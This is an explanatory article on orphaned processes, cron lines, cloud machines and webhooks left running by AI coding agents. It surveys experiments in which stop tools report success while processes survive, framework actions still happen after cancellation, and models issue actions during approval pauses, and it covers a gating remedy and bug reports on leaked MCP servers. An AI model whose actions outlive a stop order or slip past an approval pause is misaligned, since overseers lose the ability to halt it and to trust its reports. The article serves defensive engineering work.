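# Orphaned processes and scheduled jobs left running by AI agents

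## What AI agents leave running, and what keeps it running

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run shell commands and call outside services, choosing each next step based on the results. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and passes the results back. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are harnesses for programming work. An agent session is one continuous run of an agent, including its conversation.

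Most commands finish within seconds and leave only files behind, but some start things that are meant to keep running, such as a web server or a scheduled job. A leftover is anything an agent started or scheduled that is still active after the agent session has ended or the user has ordered a stop. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used agents with operating systems and found that all five can at least partially start processes. Claude Code and the agent platforms OpenHands and AutoGPT also offer scheduled work as a standard feature, while Codex CLI and Gemini CLI offer it partially or outside their default settings. Three years earlier, agents had no scheduled execution.

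Suppose a user asks an agent to watch a website's build and report when it breaks. The agent does five things:

- It starts a development server, so that it can load the pages.
- It starts a monitoring loop, a small script that checks the build every minute, and detaches it from the terminal so that nothing interrupts it.
- It adds a line to the user's cron table, the list of commands that a Unix machine runs at set times. This one runs every five minutes.
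- It rents a test machine from a cloud provider.
- It registers a webhook with the service that hosts the code repository. From then on the service sends a message to a given web address whenever somebody pushes new code.

An hour later the user types "stop". What happens to each of the five depends on what keeps it running. The operating system keeps the server and the loop running.

### Processes, orphans and zombies

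A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process a numeric process ID (PID) and a row in the process table. Every process but the first few has a parent, normally the process that started it. In the example, the harness starts a shell and the shell starts the server, so the server is a grandchild of the harness.

A process ends when it exits by itself or when a signal kills it. Signals are short numbered messages that the kernel delivers to processes. These come up constantly with leftovers:

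- SIGINT is what Ctrl-C sends.
- SIGHUP goes out when a terminal closes.
- SIGTERM asks a program to end. The program can catch it and tidy up first, or ignore it.
- SIGKILL ends the process without running any more of its code. No program can catch it.

When a process exits, the kernel keeps its exit status (zero for success) until the parent process collects it. Until then the process is a zombie. It runs no code, holds no network port, and takes up little more than its entry in the process table.

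An orphan is a process that is still running after its parent has exited. On Unix systems, a parent's exit does not by itself end its children. The kernel assigns the orphan a new parent, usually process 1 (init), which is called re-parenting, and the orphan keeps running. Bug reports about agents often call orphans "zombies", but a zombie has already finished, and its entry in the process table disappears once its parent collects its exit status. The difference matters because an orphaned development server still occupies its port and memory, and someone has to send it a signal to stop it.

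### What a harness does with a shell command

When a model asks for a shell command, it produces a piece of structured text that names the shell tool and the command. What follows differs between harnesses. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, gives an unusually full account for one of them, the open-source OpenDev:

1. The harness checks the command against permission rules and a list of forbidden patterns.
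2. It prepares the command, for instance by answering the prompts of package managers in advance.
3. It compares the command with 16 patterns typical of servers. A match sends the command to the background, whatever the model asked for.
4. It starts the process. A foreground command gets plain pipes for its output and a Unix session of its own (a set of processes that usually share one terminal). A background command gets a simulated terminal.
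5. It collects the output and cuts it at 30,000 characters.
6. It enforces time limits: 60 seconds without output, 600 seconds in all.

The harness waits for a foreground command to finish, then gives the model the output and exit status. For a background command, it returns an identifier almost immediately, and the conversation continues while the command runs. Servers need to run in the background because they never finish. Bui reports that an early version of OpenDev put a fixed time limit on every command, which invariably killed development servers.

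A command can also end up in the background without anyone having asked. OpenDev's pattern list is one way this happens. In Claude Code, according to its developer, Anthropic, a command that reaches its time limit moves to the background instead of stopping, unless it begins with `sleep`. The command text can also put a process in the background. According to Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, the tool runs commands through `bash -c` on Unix systems, and when a command uses `&` to background a process, the tool returns immediately and the process continues, though the tool does return the PID.

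In the three harnesses they tested, Li and colleagues found that a task identifier refers to a wrapper, not the process that does the work, so a harness can report a successful stop while that process keeps running.

Interrupting the harness with Ctrl-C can also leave the server running. GNU's *7.1 Job Control Basics*, part of the Bash manual, explains that keyboard signals reach only the foreground process group, the set of processes that currently has the terminal. Elsewhere, the manual notes that when a shell runs without job control, as `bash -c` normally does, commands started with `&` ignore SIGINT, the signal Ctrl-C sends.

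### Session end, crash and stop order

People say that an agent "has stopped" after three rather different events.

**The agent session ends.** When the user exits or a one-off run completes, the harness is still working and can clean up. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, says that it cleans up its background tasks at this point, including, on macOS and Linux, processes that had detached themselves from the task's shell. Anthropic's statement covers only processes. Users can also easily think a session has ended when it hasn't. Claude Code lets them move a whole session to the background, where its background tasks keep running. Closing agent view, the screen that lists these sessions, doesn't end them.

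Scheduled prompts that stopped when an agent session ended can start running again days later. According to Anthropic, if a user resumes the session, Claude Code restores most scheduled prompts that have not expired, but it does not restore background commands.

**The harness crashes.** It hits a fatal error, or the kernel kills it because memory has run out. No cleanup code runs, and any child processes become orphans.

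Closing a terminal window can leave an agent's commands running. The shell in that window receives SIGHUP and, according to GNU, an interactive shell sends the signal to all its jobs before it exits, except those the user has exempted with `disown`. The harness is one of those jobs, so it can still clean up if its developers wrote a SIGHUP handler. Without a handler, commands that the harness started in their own Unix sessions keep running, because the shell doesn't send them the signal.

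**The user gives a stop order.** Here both the harness and the agent session are still alive, and a stop order may reach less than an exit would. In Claude Code the Esc key interrupts the current turn. Anthropic lists what ends a background command:

- exit from Claude Code, or a manual stop from the task list;
- more than 5 GB of output;
- critical memory pressure while the agent session has been idle for half an hour;
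- a time limit, in unattended runs;
- the end or interruption of the subagent (a helper agent) that started the command.

An interrupted main turn is not on that list.

Typing "stop" while Claude Code is running a command does not immediately stop the command. If the user presses Enter, Claude Code holds the message until the current tool calls finish. If the user presses Ctrl+Enter to send it at once, Claude Code moves the command to the background, where it keeps running, and then gives the model the message. Whether the command is stopped depends on what the model does next. According to Bui, OpenDev checks for an interrupt ten times a second while a command runs, and kills the command and its child processes if it finds one.

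Some agents have no clear end point. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran agents for two weeks on cloud machines that stayed on around the clock. They used OpenClaw, a harness that by default starts a new agent turn every 30 minutes and has the agent work through a checklist. Closing the chat window does not stop these turns, and a forgotten checklist item is itself a leftover. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents rarely, if ever, scheduled work for themselves without explicit instructions, and that scheduled tasks frequently failed to run.

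### Five leftovers and their keepers

A leftover's keeper is the system that keeps it running. The table covers the five leftovers from the example. It assumes that the agent started the server as an ordinary background command of its harness. "Reboot" means restarting the user's own machine, and "deletion of the agent" means removing the harness and its files.

| Leftover | Keeper | Where it is recorded | What ends it | Survives a closed terminal? | Survives a reboot? | Survives deletion of the agent? |
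|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development server | Kernel | Process table; also the harness's task list while the harness runs | Its own exit, or a signal | Depends on the harness | No | Yes |
| Detached monitoring loop | Kernel | Process table | Its own exit, or a signal | Usually | No | Yes |
| Cron line | Cron, the machine's scheduler | The user's cron table | Removal of the line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
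| Cloud test machine | Cloud provider | The provider's list of resources for that account | A deletion request to the provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repository webhook | Repository host | The repository's settings | Removal of the entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same system keeps the server and the loop running, while the cron line, the cloud machine and the webhook each depend on a different one. Each of these four systems has its own record, and no single command covers them all. On the user's machine, `ps` lists the server and the loop among hundreds of other processes, and `crontab -l` lists the cron line. The cloud machine shows up only in a query to the provider under the right account, and the webhook only in the repository's settings. Because `ps` covers only one of the four records, a user who finds nothing there can't conclude that the agent has left nothing running.

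The cron line and the webhook are also easy to miss because most of the time there is no running process to find. Cron starts one every five minutes, and killing it doesn't stop the next one from starting on schedule. The webhook does nothing until somebody pushes code, which could be months away on a quiet repository.

The last column may surprise people who uninstall an agent to get rid of its work. A process that is already running continues because it does not need the harness's files. The cron line also stays. If it calls the agent's own program, cron will keep attempting to run it on schedule, and each attempt will fail. If the deleted files included the stored conversation, the user loses what may have been the only place where all five leftovers appeared together.

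The wording of a request doesn't show what will keep the job running either. An agent asked to check something every five minutes might add a line to the system's cron table, or, in Claude Code, it might use the built-in scheduling tool that Anthropic's *Tools reference* calls `CronCreate`. `crontab -l` does not list the schedules this tool creates. They fire only while Claude Code is running and idle. Recurring ones expire after seven days, which Anthropic says is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. The system's cron has no such limit. Anthropic also offers two longer-lived kinds of schedule. Desktop tasks run on the user's machine without an open agent session, and cloud tasks run on Anthropic's servers even when the user's computer is off. An event in a repository can also trigger a cloud task, much as it triggers the webhook.

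Some processes are left running for good reason. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*, which documents a similar facility from the container software company, advises users to stop servers and watchers "when they are no longer needed", implying that they may be needed for a while. The user in the example may well have the development server open in a browser tab. "Stop" could have meant only the watching or everything the agent had started, and none of the four mechanisms that keep processes running records which one the user meant.

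## Experiments on whether stopping an agent stops its work

After a stop order, the harness may still start new commands, a command already running may continue, or an action may reach the outside world after the software has confirmed the stop. Researchers tested for all three failures in 2026, on coding harnesses, a desktop harness and the programming libraries developers use to build their own agents. Most of the tests show only whether a failure occurred in one version of one program.

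### Stopping a background task by its identifier

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, experiment E12 in a series of thirteen, on Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and process table, and had no internet access. The harnesses took the task from the command line and ran without their interactive screens. Afterwards the researchers inspected the container's processes, its files, and what the harness had saved about the agent session.

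A local relay connected all three harnesses to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, so differences between harnesses can't come from differences between models. In many runs, a script replaced the model and issued the harness's own tool calls, which shows what the harness does regardless of what a model would have chosen. In other runs, the real model made the decisions. The stop test used only scripted runs, five for each harness.

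| Harness | Way of stopping a background task | Result in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `TaskStop`, a tool that takes the task's identifier | The tool reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running |
| Codex CLI | Ctrl-C, sent to the task's terminal session | The task stopped |
| Gemini CLI | None | The harness could list background processes but had no tool to stop them |

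After `TaskStop`, the surviving process in Claude Code had init as its parent. Its old parent must therefore have exited, and that parent was presumably the wrapper to which the task identifier refers. Li and colleagues describe the wrapper as a shell only for Gemini CLI, but a shell would also explain what happened in Claude Code:

1. The harness starts a shell to run the command and records that shell as the task.
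2. The shell starts the real program, say a development server, as its child.
3. On a stop, the harness sends a signal to the shell, and the shell exits.
4. The kernel delivers a signal only to the process it is addressed to. The server receives nothing and becomes an orphan.
5. The harness finds that the recorded process has gone and reports success.

The report of success would then be wrong about the server, since only the shell had stopped. Because the list entry is deleted, a model would have no identifier to use in a second attempt, and a user would see an empty task list while the server still held its port.

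Codex CLI avoids the problem because Ctrl-C sends SIGINT to the terminal's whole foreground process group, which normally includes both the shell and the program it is running, so the harness doesn't need to work out which process to stop. A harness can also signal a process group directly. But a program can catch or ignore SIGINT, and Ctrl-C would probably miss a process that has detached from the terminal, such as the monitoring loop in the earlier example.

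In Gemini CLI, a model can still run `kill` through the shell tool. But if it used the identifier from the harness's list, it would target the wrapper shell, probably with the same result as in Claude Code.

Before running the experiment, Li and colleagues had concluded from documentation that these harnesses offered no stable handle on a process. The experiment showed that a handle exists but identifies the wrong thing. They ask for identifiers that cover a process and its descendants, and for harnesses to check that a stop has worked before reporting it.

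### How far five runs go

Five successes in five runs are only modest evidence that a behaviour is reliable. Li and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around an observed proportion. When all *n* runs give the same result, the lower end of the interval is *n* / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For five runs this is 5 / 8.84, or 0.57, so the data are still compatible with a behaviour that occurs only 57% of the time. Raising the lower end to 0.95 would take 73 runs without an exception. Li and colleagues therefore say only that no exception occurred in five runs.

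The main doubt about the stop test may be whether a different command, shell or operating system would give the same result, rather than the run-to-run variation that the interval reflects. The interval treats each run as an independent draw, but a script issues the same calls every time, so a sixth run would probably have looked like the first five.

The scripted design also leaves out anything a model might do to make up for a faulty stop. Such behavior mattered in another experiment in the series, in which Li and colleagues changed a file between an agent's read and its write to see whether the agent would overwrite the change. Most of the tools had no check against this, yet the change survived in all 99 valid runs with a real model, because the model read the file again or only appended to it. A model might likewise run `ps` after `TaskStop`, find the server and kill it, but it has little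 reason to look when `TaskStop` has just reported success.

Li and colleagues also list nine mistakes that had produced false results in their own runs before they corrected them. Several would spoil almost any test for leftovers:

- **Trusting the tool's output.** One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused to run. The researchers therefore judged every result by the state of the container.
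- **Looking for the newest process.** The agent's own commands are newer than the process under test. A recognisable marker in the command line is a safer guide.
- **Looking too late.** Some processes disappear when the harness exits, because the harness cleans them up. A scan after that point misses them.
- **Searching for words.** A search for tools with "kill" in their names also finds `activate_skill`.

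Claude Code cleans up its background tasks when an agent session ends, so the process that survived `TaskStop` may still end when the user exits. If so, the failure lasts only until the session ends, which might take a few minutes, or several days if the session is left open in a terminal. E12 doesn't show whether the process ends on exit, because it only tested stopping the task.

Repeatedly sampling the process table can also miss processes. In a separate experiment on how agents read files, it missed one of fifteen short-lived helper processes. A server that runs for hours is much easier to detect than a job that runs for a second every five minutes.

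### A scheduled task after a resume

In experiment E6, Li and colleagues created a durable scheduled task in Claude Code, resumed the agent session, and checked whether the task was still there and whether it ran when due. The task was still there, but it did not run within the 200 seconds they waited.

Claude Code runs such schedules only while it is idle. A run without an interactive screen may never be idle, because it works through its task and then exits. The 200 seconds without activity are therefore weak evidence of what the same task would do in an ordinary session left open at a prompt.

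The resumed session kept the schedule but not the permission mode. A task that a user created while Claude Code could act without asking may therefore resume under stricter rules and could stall waiting for approval. Li and colleagues think a harness should ask the user again about every schedule it restores. At present, the user has to remember that the schedule exists.

### A harness that starts nothing new

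"Stopped" can also mean that the harness starts no further work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that every harness builder has to make, each with a rule and a way to test it. Many of the tests replace the model provider with a script that sends prepared replies, including some that break off halfway. Joshi then applied this checklist to their own desktop harness, Crewroom, where 11 items held, 14 did not, and 5 went untested.

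Stopping is one of the items that did not hold. Its core rule is that after a stop, the harness starts no new tools and sends no new requests to the model. Crewroom had passed a scripted test of that rule, but an item fails if any tested part of it fails. Two other clauses of the stopping rule are marked "Open", which Joshi uses for points that are unresolved or that proved false in Crewroom and have not yet been fixed.

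The core rule also does little about leftover processes, because it covers only new tools and new requests. A harness could comply fully while a build script started before the stop kept running for ten minutes.

Joshi describes how a command can be left running even when nobody has stopped the agent. To save time, some harnesses start a tool call as soon as its arguments arrive, before the model's reply is complete. If the connection then drops, the harness discards the partial reply and requests a new one. A command started from the discarded reply can keep running, with no record of it in the conversation. The model never receives the command's identifier, so it can't use it to stop the command.

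As a safeguard, Crewroom starts only read-only calls before a reply is complete, and stops them if it discards the reply. Joshi tested this by cutting off a reply during an early read, then checking for leftover processes and unmatched results. Crewroom passed on the read-only rule but failed the wider test item, because it treated a reply that closed without a stated reason as complete.

Another item requires exactly one recorded result for every call the model issues, even if the user stopped the turn before the call began. Crewroom met this requirement, but had to handle 21 distinct outcomes in its code to do so. The record matters after a stop because the model sees it in the next turn. If a call has no recorded result, the model has no basis for answering when the user later asks whether the server is still up.

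Joshi also describes a way for a harness to check for unfinished work before a turn closes. The harness can require the model to end its turn by calling a finishing tool, which lets the harness look for pending background work first, whereas ending the turn with plain text does not.

The results cover one harness, which its builder assessed without a second rater, and Joshi does not claim that they hold elsewhere. However, the builder reported mostly failures, and bias in favour of one's own product would be expected to produce fewer of them.

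### Cancelled runs whose actions still happen

Many agents run on frameworks, which are libraries that handle the loop between model and tools for a developer's program. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) cancelled runs in six of these frameworks and measured whether a tool's action still happened after the program had received notice of the cancellation.

The tests use no model. Each is about the smallest program that could show the failure, with an ordinary function standing in for an agent's tool. The function adds a line to a log at the point where a real tool could no longer undo its action, such as when it hands an email over for delivery. Khan set the condition for failure before each test. In the cancellation tests, the framework fails if the caller sees the cancellation and the line appears in the log afterwards. The time-limit tests use the same condition, with a deadline instead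 of a cancellation.

| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a worker thread | Cancelled, asynchronous tool | Deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Action still happens | Stops | Action still happens |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Action still happens | No result | Stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Action still happens | Stops | Action still happens |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Action still happens | Stops | Stops; refuses to put a time limit on a blocking tool |
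| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Action still happens | No result | Caller waits past the deadline, and the action happens |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Does not apply | Action still happens | Action still happens |

All six frameworks let an action through after a cancellation in at least one arrangement. The pattern follows from how the languages handle waiting.

A process can have many threads, or lines of execution. In Python's asynchronous style, one thread switches between tasks whenever a task waits for something, such as a reply from a server. Cancelling a task raises an error at the point where it is waiting, so a tool that waits in this way stops there. A blocking tool would hold up everything else, so frameworks move it to a separate worker thread. Cancellation then ends only the wait for that thread, which keeps running until its work is done. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools keep running,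 because the language has no way to interrupt a promise, its object for a result that is still to come. LangGraph.js acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still happened.

A developer who rewrites an asynchronous tool as a blocking one may therefore break cancellation, even though the user still presses the same button and gets the same confirmation.

The OpenAI Agents SDK's handling of deadlines shows that frameworks can do better. If a developer tries to set the SDK's time limit on a blocking tool that it couldn't cancel, the SDK rejects the setting during setup. This is inconvenient for the developer, but it avoids offering a time limit that the SDK can't enforce. The test is less fair to LangGraph and the Microsoft framework, because neither release has a time limit for whole runs and Khan had to impose one from outside.

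Khan calls actions that follow a cancellation "cancellation orphans" and those that follow a deadline "timeout zombies". Both terms differ from their Unix meanings, because the surviving thread belongs to a process that is still running. The kernel therefore re-parents nothing, and an ordinary `ps` listing shows the process but not its individual threads. Killing the process would end the thread, but it would also end everything else the program was doing, possibly including other users' agents.

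Khan does not report what share of cancelled runs leave something behind. The tests are deterministic and give a yes-or-no result for each framework. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments, and LangGraph's was also the same in two successive releases. How often real cancellations go wrong depends on how often they happen while a blocking tool is running, and the tests can't measure that because they always cancel at that moment.

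Framework makers could object that they never promised that stopping an agent would stop its work, and Khan concedes that no vendor states this guarantee as a formal specification. Khan bases the case on function names, documentation and advice to practitioners. Khan describes a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which behaviours are bugs. Whether a behaviour counts as a bug is unlikely to matter much to a user whose email was sent after the cancellation.

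### Cancellation that depends on the tool

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running jobs that records each step so that a job can continue after a crash. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative, meaning that the engine passes on the request and the running code has to detect it.

A running step receives a cancellation through heartbeats, short messages it sends to the engine to report that it is still working. Temporal documents no other way for a cancellation to reach a running step. Khan wrote two versions of one blocking step, identical except that one sent heartbeats. The version without heartbeats completed its action after the caller had received notice of the cancellation. The other received the cancellation and did nothing further. Khan limited each step to a single attempt, so an automatic retry couldn't explain the late action.

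Even with heartbeats, the code can keep running until its next check. A step that reports once a minute may run for most of a minute after a stop request.

SIGKILL can stop an operating-system process without its cooperation, provided the signal goes to the right process. The Claude Code failure therefore differs from those in the frameworks, because the harness could have stopped the server but apparently targeted the wrong process. SIGKILL cannot target a single worker thread, so the fix has to be in the tool's own code or in something between the tool and the outside world.

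### Actions during an approval pause

Users also expect nothing to happen while an agent waits for their approval. Khan tested whether this holds in the five frameworks that can pause before an action (CrewAI asks for comments only afterwards), and all five let some actions run during the wait. For example, an agent may decide in one step to ask for approval and to issue a refund. The request pauses only its own branch of the program, so the refund goes ahead in a parallel branch and the money has gone by the time the user clicks "reject".

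To find out exactly which actions get through, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph:

- All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request happened during the pause.
- None of the 331 parallel actions that were due in a later step did.
- None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch did.

LangGraph's pause thus prevents the next step from starting but lets the current one finish. Joshi's core rule makes nearly the same distinction, between new work and work already in progress, and leftovers come from the work already in progress.

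In this part of the study, Khan connected four real models to LangGraph and ran each model on three tasks, 100 times per task. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action happened during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek for none. None of the runs involved a cancellation, so this is not a rate of failed cancellations.

### A gate that refuses late actions

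Khan also built a remedy, a separate program called SoundGate that rules on every action before it takes place. The developer puts a small wrapper around each tool that changes something outside the agent. Before acting, the wrapper sends the gate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note on whether it needs approval. The gate then goes through its rules in a fixed order:

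1. If the run has been cancelled, refuse.
2. If the same action has already gone ahead in this run, refuse the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Cancellation takes precedence over approval, so a late approval can't revive an action from a cancelled run. Khan repeated the cancellation tests with the gate in place, five times for each framework. In all six frameworks, the surviving code eventually requested permission to act, and the gate refused. The gate's record of cancellations also survived when Khan killed and restarted it, because it can write each decision to disk before answering.

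The gate adds little delay. A request took a median of 53 microseconds in a local test. Khan also ran 20 simulated customer-service conversations with the gate and 20 without. The gate added about a millisecond to each change the agent made, in conversations that lasted over half a minute, and it let all 20 legitimate changes through. The wrapper is 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, but finding every tool that needs one takes more work. If the gate goes down, the wrappers block all changes until it is back.

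A tool that someone forgot to route through the gate bypasses it. To prevent this, Khan has the kernel block all network connections from the tool's process except the one to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error on first use. An agent could still write to the cron table, because the network block doesn't cover files. Khan also tested a kernel filter that refuses such writes, which closes the gap for tools that don't need to write files or that have a single folder set aside for them.

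The gate stops late actions, and Khan is explicit that the code behind them may keep running. Applied to the five leftovers from the earlier example, it would do less than one might hope:

- The development server needs no permission to go on holding its port and memory.
- The monitoring loop would keep checking the build, since reading is not an action that the gate controls.
- The cloud machine, the webhook and the cron line would all have received permission before the stop, and the gate doesn't undo what it has released.

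The first rule also complicates clean-up. A request to delete the cloud machine is a change to the outside world, so the gate would refuse it if the agent sent it under the name of the cancelled run. Any clean-up after a stop would need its own run.

The gate would be most useful when the stop arrived just before a tool created something that would be left running. If the user cancelled while a blocking tool was still preparing its request for the cloud machine, the gate would refuse the request and billing would never begin. Khan designed both the tests and the remedy, so an independent trial would add a good deal, but the case for refusing late requests doesn't depend on the exact timings.

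### Frequency and later versions

None of these experiments measured how often agents leave processes or jobs running in ordinary use. That depends on how often agents start something long-lived, how often users stop the agent while it is active, and how often it keeps running afterward. The experiments deliberately created the first two conditions and measured how often the process or job kept running.

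Khan's results on approval pauses show that a failure that always occurs under test conditions can be rare or common in practice, depending on the work. Whenever a model in the live LangGraph runs put a controlled action next to an approval request, the action went through. But the models differed greatly in how often they did this, and Khan had picked the three tasks because they tended to provoke it. In a broader set of ten tasks, also written for the purpose, GPT-4o combined a controlled action with a harmless lookup in 14% of the runs in which it used the controlled tool. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks written by other researchers, two models never produced that combination in 71 opportunities.

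Khan searched the public bug trackers of all six frameworks and found two direct reports of cancellation failures. In one, a LangGraph component did not stop when cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. These reports show that the failures happen to real users, but not how often, because there is no count of all cancelled runs and users who don't notice a late action won't report it.

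The results also apply only to the releases tested, and Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors, so the fault in `TaskStop` may already be fixed. Anyone can repeat the test on a newer version by having the agent start a background command with an unusual word in its command line and stop it by its identifier, then searching the process table for that word while the harness is still open.

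## Bug reports, a live study and cloud bills

Outside controlled tests, people tend to notice a leftover process or job by its side effects, such as a slow machine, a fan at full speed or a charge on a card. This may be hours or days after the agent session ended. Hardly any of the published cases involve an order to stop. In most, the work kept running after a conversation or subagent ended or a window closed. In others, the agent itself was still running but nobody was watching it.

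### MCP servers that outlive their conversations

Many bug reports concern MCP servers, helper programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A server might control a web browser or query a database. Only servers that run locally can pile up on the user's machine. The harness starts each of these as a child process and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output. It reaches remote servers over the web.

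They pile up in much the same way in Codex, in the code editor Cursor, which has a built-in agent, and in Antigravity, a similar editor from Google:

1. The user lists the servers in a settings file, each with the command that starts it.
2. A new conversation, subagent or editor window begins, and the harness runs every command on the list.
3. Each command may start several processes. In one Antigravity setup, a Bash shell started the package runner npm, which started the server itself.
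4. The conversation, subagent or window ends, but the harness does not terminate the processes that it started for it.
5. The next one gets a complete new set.

The number of processes therefore grows with every use of the agent, even if the user never adds another tool. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem*, an article from April 2026, projects that 40 Codex subagents with five servers each would leave 400 processes using about 14 GB of memory, assuming two processes per server and about 35 MB per process.

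The article also traces the fault through Codex's code. Each subagent gets its own connection manager, the component that starts the MCP servers. When the subagent finishes, a shutdown routine terminates its shell commands but leaves the connection manager alone. Codex has code that kills a server's whole process group, but that code runs only when no other part of the program still refers to the connection. The connection manager keeps its references, so the code never runs. A user proposed an 11-line fix that empties the manager's list at shutdown. Codex would then send each process group SIGTERM, then SIGKILL if the processes did not exit.

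The table shows what users counted. The Codex figures come from the same article, which summarises three issues on Codex's public bug tracker. The Cursor figures come from Aniket_B's *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart*. The Antigravity figures come from two posts on Google's developer forum, *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends* and *[Bug] MCP Servers Spawn Per-Workspace*. Swap is disk space that the system uses when memory runs short.

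| Product | Processes | Memory | What they outlived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex app 0.98.0, issue #12491 | 1,319 Codex processes and 1,537 Node processes, from five configured servers | About 37 GB, plus 40 GB of swap, on a 64 GB machine | Finished tasks |
| Codex CLI 0.120.0, issue #17574 | 791 | About 13.5 GB | Subagents |
| Codex, issue #17832 | 213 pairs, all from one browser-control server | 13.6 GB on a 36 GB machine | Subagents |
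| Cursor 2.6.22 | 7 orphans after one restart, 42 after five | Not stated | Restarts of the editor |
| Antigravity 1.22.2 | 1,706 from one database server, in about 11 days | 14.4 GB, by the user's own total | Conversations |
| Antigravity on Windows | A separate set for each workspace | About 10 GB while idle | Closed workspaces |

Aniket_B's count is the most convincing of these because it tracks the processes over time. A script recorded each process's parent. At every reload, the parent of the seven active servers changed from Cursor to process 1, and Cursor started seven new ones. The total of 42 is slightly off, but this doesn't affect the pattern. Five restarts at seven orphans each should leave 35, and 42 is six sets of seven, so one restart may have gone uncounted or may have left two sets behind.

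The Antigravity figures are less consistent. At the stated average of 65 MB, 1,706 processes would need about 111 GB, not 14.4 GB. The user counted every process whose command line contained the server's name, which includes the shell and npm as well as the server itself, so the 1,706 processes might be fewer than 600 servers. That may explain part of the discrepancy, but it still doesn't produce the stated total. A more direct measurement is swap use, which fell by about 28 GB as soon as the user killed the leftovers of all the affected servers.

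### Orphans, or children that Codex no longer uses

It is unclear whether the Codex processes were orphans. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* describes them as moving to process 1, as they would if their parent had exited. But it also recommends restarting Codex to clear them, which would not normally affect processes that had already moved to process 1. In *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, a user who ran MCP servers in Docker containers wrote that the servers went away only when Codex exited. This suggests that Codex was still their parent and had stopped using them.

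A cleanup that looks for children of process 1 finds orphaned servers but misses unused ones that are still children of a running Codex. Killing every server by name kills both, but it also kills any server that an agent still needs. In *Codex Subagents spawn tons of MCP instances*, a user killed several supposedly orphaned processes and promptly got an error from the running Codex. Killing a server frees its memory whether or not it is orphaned, so the 13.6 GB that another user recovered by killing servers doesn't prove that they were orphans, although *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* treats it as proof.

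Cursor's staff told Aniket_B that the fault was known and that several other users had reported it. Staff had also confirmed it earlier, in *MCP server process leak*, without giving a date for a fix. OpenAI added a step to Codex 0.128.0 that terminates local MCP servers on shutdown. This helps when a subagent finishes but Codex keeps running only if that counts as a shutdown. The evidence for Antigravity consists of users' reports.

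Cursor's staff also pointed to a fix that some MCP server developers have adopted. When the editor exits, the kernel closes the pipe to the server's standard input. The server can watch for this and exit, even if the editor crashed without sending a signal. This would probably not help with Codex subagents, because a running Codex that still holds the connection would also keep the pipe open.

### Test runs that outlive the editor

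An agent's own shell commands can also keep running. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* describes a new workstation that had become slow while running Cursor on Windows with the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows. Four test runs had outlived both the agent session and the editor, and each had been using about one full processor core for between 19 and more than 25 hours. No terminal in Cursor showed them. Their command lines matched commands from an earlier agent session, and their parent process was WSL's init.

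That init had the process ID 2662 rather than 1, so a search for children of process 1 would have missed all four.

The user suspected that Cursor failed to clean up when it closed. Cursor's staff instead described a known bug in which the wrapper that sandboxes the agent's commands can hang as it starts, and when the agent tries again, the earlier attempt is left behind. By that account, the leftovers begin to accumulate while Cursor is still open. One of the surviving command lines fits this explanation, because it kills an earlier process and then restarts the test. But the original session was no longer accessible, so nobody could retrace what the agent had done.

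Staff suggested switching to Cursor's older terminal tool, which does not use the wrapper. The user would then lose the sandbox's protection as well.

In *Possible memory leak with test command?*, another Cursor user found that Vitest, which runs JavaScript tests, stayed in memory after many conversations had ended. Staff again called it a known issue and blamed background terminals that do not shut down properly. The user then gave the agent a command that runs the tests once instead of watching the files for changes, and Vitest processes were no longer left behind.

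The agent's choice of command was also a cause. The job needed one result, but the agent ran a command that watches for changes and is meant to keep running. Cursor should arguably still have stopped the command when the session ended, but the user didn't have to wait for Cursor to change.

### A process listing that multiplied processes

A harness needs a list of its child processes before it can clean them up. *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug* describes a case in which making this list left a Mac unable to open a new terminal or even a browser tab, because the user account had reached its process limit.

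Claude Code was running `pgrep -P` followed by a process ID, which should return only that process's children. But the Mac had an old version of `pgrep`, left over from a migration between two generations of Apple computer, that ignores the `-P` option and returns every process on the system. The developer suspects that Claude Code then looked up the children of each process returned. The Mac normally ran about 540 processes, so the first call would return about 540 IDs. Looking up each of those would return another 540, for a total of more than 290,000 in the second round.

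These were true zombies, left by `pgrep` runs that had finished. The developer grouped them by parent, found that almost all belonged to one Claude Code process, and killed that process. The count returned to normal at once, as expected, because process 1 inherits zombies when their parent dies and collects their exit statuses.

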